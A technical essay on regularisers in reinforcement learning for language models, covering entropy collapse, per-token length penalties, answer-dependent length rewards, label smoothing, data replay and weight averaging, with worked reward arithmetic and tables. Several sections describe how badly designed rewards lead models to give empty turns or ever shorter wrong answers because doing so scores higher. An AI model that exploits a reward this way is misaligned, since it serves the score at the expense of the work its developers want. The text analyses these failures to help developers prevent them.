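In Yu and colleagues' Clip-Cov run with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Responses ran to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then most groups contained only failures, so their rewards gave no training signal, and Clip-Cov rarely restricted any tokens. This is a single run, but it shows that a method for slowing entropy loss may do nothing to reverse a collapse. KL-Cov has a similar limit because it compares the model with a recent version of itself, which may already have collapsed.

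### When a cost per token favours an empty turn

Developers add length penalties because reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for a simple problem. The plainest version gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts a cost c for every token. An answer of ℓ tokens that is right with probability p then earns p − c · ℓ on average, and an empty turn, with its single end-of-sequence token, earns −c. Answering is worthwhile only if:

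p > c · (ℓ − 1)

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested such a reward on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with c = 0.005 and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04. Applying the reward to the published accuracies and lengths gives:

| Test | Before: accuracy, tokens | Before: reward | After 50 steps: accuracy, tokens | After 50 steps: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (easy) | 97.8%, 41.3 | 0.77 | 83.9%, 17.7 | 0.75 |
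| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 | 0.15 | 35.6%, 29.4 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 | −0.33 | 8.1%, 39.5 | −0.12 |

On GSM8K, the reward rose although accuracy fell by 18 points. On GSM-Hard, an empty turn would have earned a reward of −0.005, far more than the model earned before or after training. Answers of the original length would have had to be right 48% of the time to earn more. The results stop at step 50, when the model was still writing short answers, so they show the direction of the change but not its endpoint. The same length penalty would be far too large for a reasoning model, since a 500-token answer would lose 2.5 points of reward even if it were correct.

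GRPO strengthens the pressure towards shorter responses on hard questions. If all the responses in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a shorter response the same advantage however small the penalty coefficient c is. On questions that the model always gets wrong, GRPO therefore only trains it to give shorter wrong answers.

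### Reasoning models that shortened too far

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a bonus for short, correct answers. Some runs also applied a small length term to wrong answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Length term | Step 600 | Step 1,200 |
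|---|---|---|
| Right answers only, first run | 88.0%, 3,937 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Right answers only, second run | 80.6%, 1,634 | 59.6%, 591 |
| Wrong answers too, weight 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.8%, 901 |
| Wrong answers too, weight 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 61.8%, 991 |
| Wrong answers too, weight 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a length term on wrong answers causes the collapse. These five runs alone are weak evidence. If one of the five was going to survive regardless of the reward, there was a 40% chance that it would be one of the two without such a term. But Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern across 11 reward designs, which makes their conclusion more credible.

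Their explanation is less secure. They assume that the term penalised long wrong answers, but the formula they print for these runs penalises short ones most. They also say the advantage grows without limit when all the answers in a group are wrong and similar in length, but because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantage can't exceed about 3.9 in their groups of 16.

A model can become too brief even without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened responses almost to nothing, as the model learned to skip its reasoning. A reward for good reasoning steps prevented this, but responses then grew without limit unless the developers also penalised length.

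Shortening responses usually does no harm at first. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness within groups. Early in training, shorter responses were more often right, but this advantage faded as the penalty continued. Larger penalties made both response length and training accuracy fall faster. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. A developer can stop increasing the penalty when length and correctness are no longer correlated.

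### Length rewards that depend on the answer

The most common fix is to apply the length term only to correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 − γ · ℓ and a wrong one gets 0. An empty turn also gets 0, so an attempt with any chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than an empty turn, as long as γ · ℓ stays below 1. At γ = 0.005, a correct answer of more than 200 tokens gets less than an empty turn, so the developer needs to cap the deduction.

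*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity only in correct answers with rewarding it in all answers. Rewarding it only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses. But Lee and colleagues' second run shows that this rule can still shorten answers too far, because a short correct answer still scores higher than a long one.

Several methods reduce the pressure to be brief when accuracy falls. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) compares accuracy during training with the original model's, raising the length penalty while accuracy holds up and lowering it when accuracy drops. Lee and colleagues combine a similar rule with a length budget based on the model's recent correct answers. Their method shortened responses on MATH-500 by 62% and kept accuracy close to the starting model's. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*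 (2025) describes a simpler precaution by Light-R1's developers, who limited the reward for brevity to prevent an early "length collapse".

Poor training can also cause some of the damage that developers blame on length penalties. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) simply cuts off long responses, but combines this with a higher upper clipping limit, rewards normalised over the whole batch, and resampling of uninformative groups. Outputs became over 70% shorter, and accuracy was higher than with earlier methods. NVIDIA names entropy collapse as one cause of the accuracy lost in previous attempts.

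### Minimum lengths and penalties for not ending

Before reasoning models, developers mostly worried about replies that were too long. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer on one question-answering dataset from 100 to 230 tokens, and that length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of their three datasets.

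They also tested a reward based only on a target length L:

R = 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

With a target length L of 156 tokens, an answer of that length scores 1, one of 78 tokens scores 0.5, and a blank reply scores about 0. Adding this score to an ordinary reward would discourage both blank replies and rambling, but a refusal padded to 156 tokens would also score 1. A developer can instead block the end-of-sequence token for the first few positions, which prevents blank replies, but the model may still tend to end replies early once the developer removes the block.

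Penalties for a missing end-of-sequence token discourage responses that never finish, but they also push the model towards shorter replies. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to a response that exceeds the length limit, which is worse than the score for a wrong answer, because about 10% of the model's responses contained excessive repetition. If a wrong answer and an empty turn both earn 0, an attempt has a higher expected reward than an empty turn only when it is more likely to be right than to exceed the limit.

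*DAPO* uses a gradual length penalty. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the deduction then grows steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, even the longest right answer scores above a short wrong one. But on a problem the model can't solve, a wrong answer of 20,480 tokens earns −2, while a blank reply earns −1. Giving blank replies −2 as well would remove that advantage.

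### A warning from machine translation

A regulariser can penalise length even if nobody designed it to. One example is label smoothing, which helped to make empty translations the most probable ones. It stops a model from becoming overconfident by training it to give the correct next word a probability that is typically about 0.9 instead of 1, and to spread the rest over the vocabulary.

The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, so even a perfect translation loses about 0.1 in log-probability per word, which is close to the loss per word in Shi and colleagues' example. These losses add up, so smoothing favours the empty translation more as the sentence gets longer.

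The same arithmetic applies to any term that is summed over tokens. Before training, a developer can calculate the term's penalty for a normal answer, a one-line refusal and an empty turn.

### Mixing earlier data back in

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, got worse at some standard language tests during reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reduced these losses by continuing to train on ordinary text at the same time:

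J = E[r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + γ · E[ln π(d)]

The first part is the usual reward with a KL penalty. In the second, d is a passage of pre-training text and γ is the weight on predicting it. Adding the second part worked better than raising β. It preserves general language ability, but probably does little to keep an assistant answering. Few pre-training passages contain a user's request followed by an assistant's reply, so a model could predict pre-training text well and still end its turn immediately after every question.

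Replaying supervised examples is more direct, because they show complete answers in the assistant's own format. The added term is γ · E[ln π(y* | x)], where y* is the example answer. If the model answers with probability p, this term pushes up the log-odds of answering with strength γ(1 − p). Because this strength has no factor of p, it is still nearly at its maximum when the model answers only one prompt in 10,000, while an entropy bonus has almost no effect at that point.

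In the even mix of easy and hard questions, the reward's push against answering balances the replay term when p = γ/1.475:

| Weight on replay, γ | Share of questions the model still answers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 34% |

Replay therefore prevents total silence but doesn't correct the reward. It also encourages answers to hard questions unless the examples include suitable abstentions. Misplaced refusals in the replayed data are worse, because if a share s of the examples are refusals, the push towards answering becomes γ(1 − s − p), and the replay term favours refusing once p exceeds 1 − s.

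The tool-use experiments by Hao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for mixing in supervised steps. Meta applied the same principle to single-turn training with its likelihood term for Llama 3. Later tests of that term found lower win rates, which show the harm of copying mediocre examples.

Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell further during reinforcement learning when they trained on fewer problems and, in most cases, when the problems were more alike. But training on about 600 problems gave roughly the same accuracy as training on 17,000, so measuring accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the larger drop in entropy.

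### Averaging weights

Averaging combines models after training. A developer can blend the trained weights with the starting weights:

θ = (1 − w) · θ_start + w · θ_trained

Here w is the share taken from the trained model. Meta averaged models from runs with different data and settings at each stage of Llama 3's later training. *DLER* includes a selective form of merging that recovers the original model's accuracy while keeping most responses concise. NVIDIA recommends this selective merging when training data is scarce.

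Averaging the trained weights with the starting weights is less promising after a full collapse. Suppose the starting model answers 88% of questions and the trained one answers 0.01%. If the log-odds of answering changed linearly with the blend ratio, an equal blend would answer fewer than 3%. Getting back to 50% would require a blend with about 82% of the weight on the starting model, which would also remove most of what training had taught. Real networks don't change this evenly, so the developer should measure coverage at several blend ratios. Averaging checkpoints that have all collapsed is unlikely to help.

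### Choosing a term and watching for its side effect

| Regulariser | Failure it addresses | Side effect | Quantity to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Responses becoming identical | Random errors or a sudden rise in entropy; almost no effect once answers are rare | Entropy at the first position; distinct responses per group |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Rare good responses growing too slowly | Rare stock replies also grow faster | First-position probability of ending or refusing |
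| Clip-Cov or KL-Cov | Rapid loss of entropy | No way back from a near-total collapse | Share of groups with identical rewards |
| Cost per token | Needlessly long answers | Empty turns on hard questions | Accuracy and length, separately for easy and hard questions |
| Length reward for right answers only | Needlessly long answers | Reasoning can still become too short | Correlation between length and correctness |
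| Minimum or target length | Empty turns and very short replies | Padding and long refusals | Completed-action rate |
| Penalty for not ending | Endless or repetitive responses | Giving up early on hard problems | Length of failed responses; empty-turn rate |
| Label smoothing | Overconfidence | Lower scores for long outputs than for empty ones | Log-probability of an empty output and of a full answer |
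| Pre-training text | Loss of general language ability | Little protection against refusals and empty turns | General language tests, alongside coverage |
| Supervised replay | Loss of the habit of answering | Copies weak answers and misplaced refusals | Refusal rate in the replayed examples |
| Weight averaging | Abilities lost in training | Removes some of what the model learned | Coverage and accuracy at several blends |
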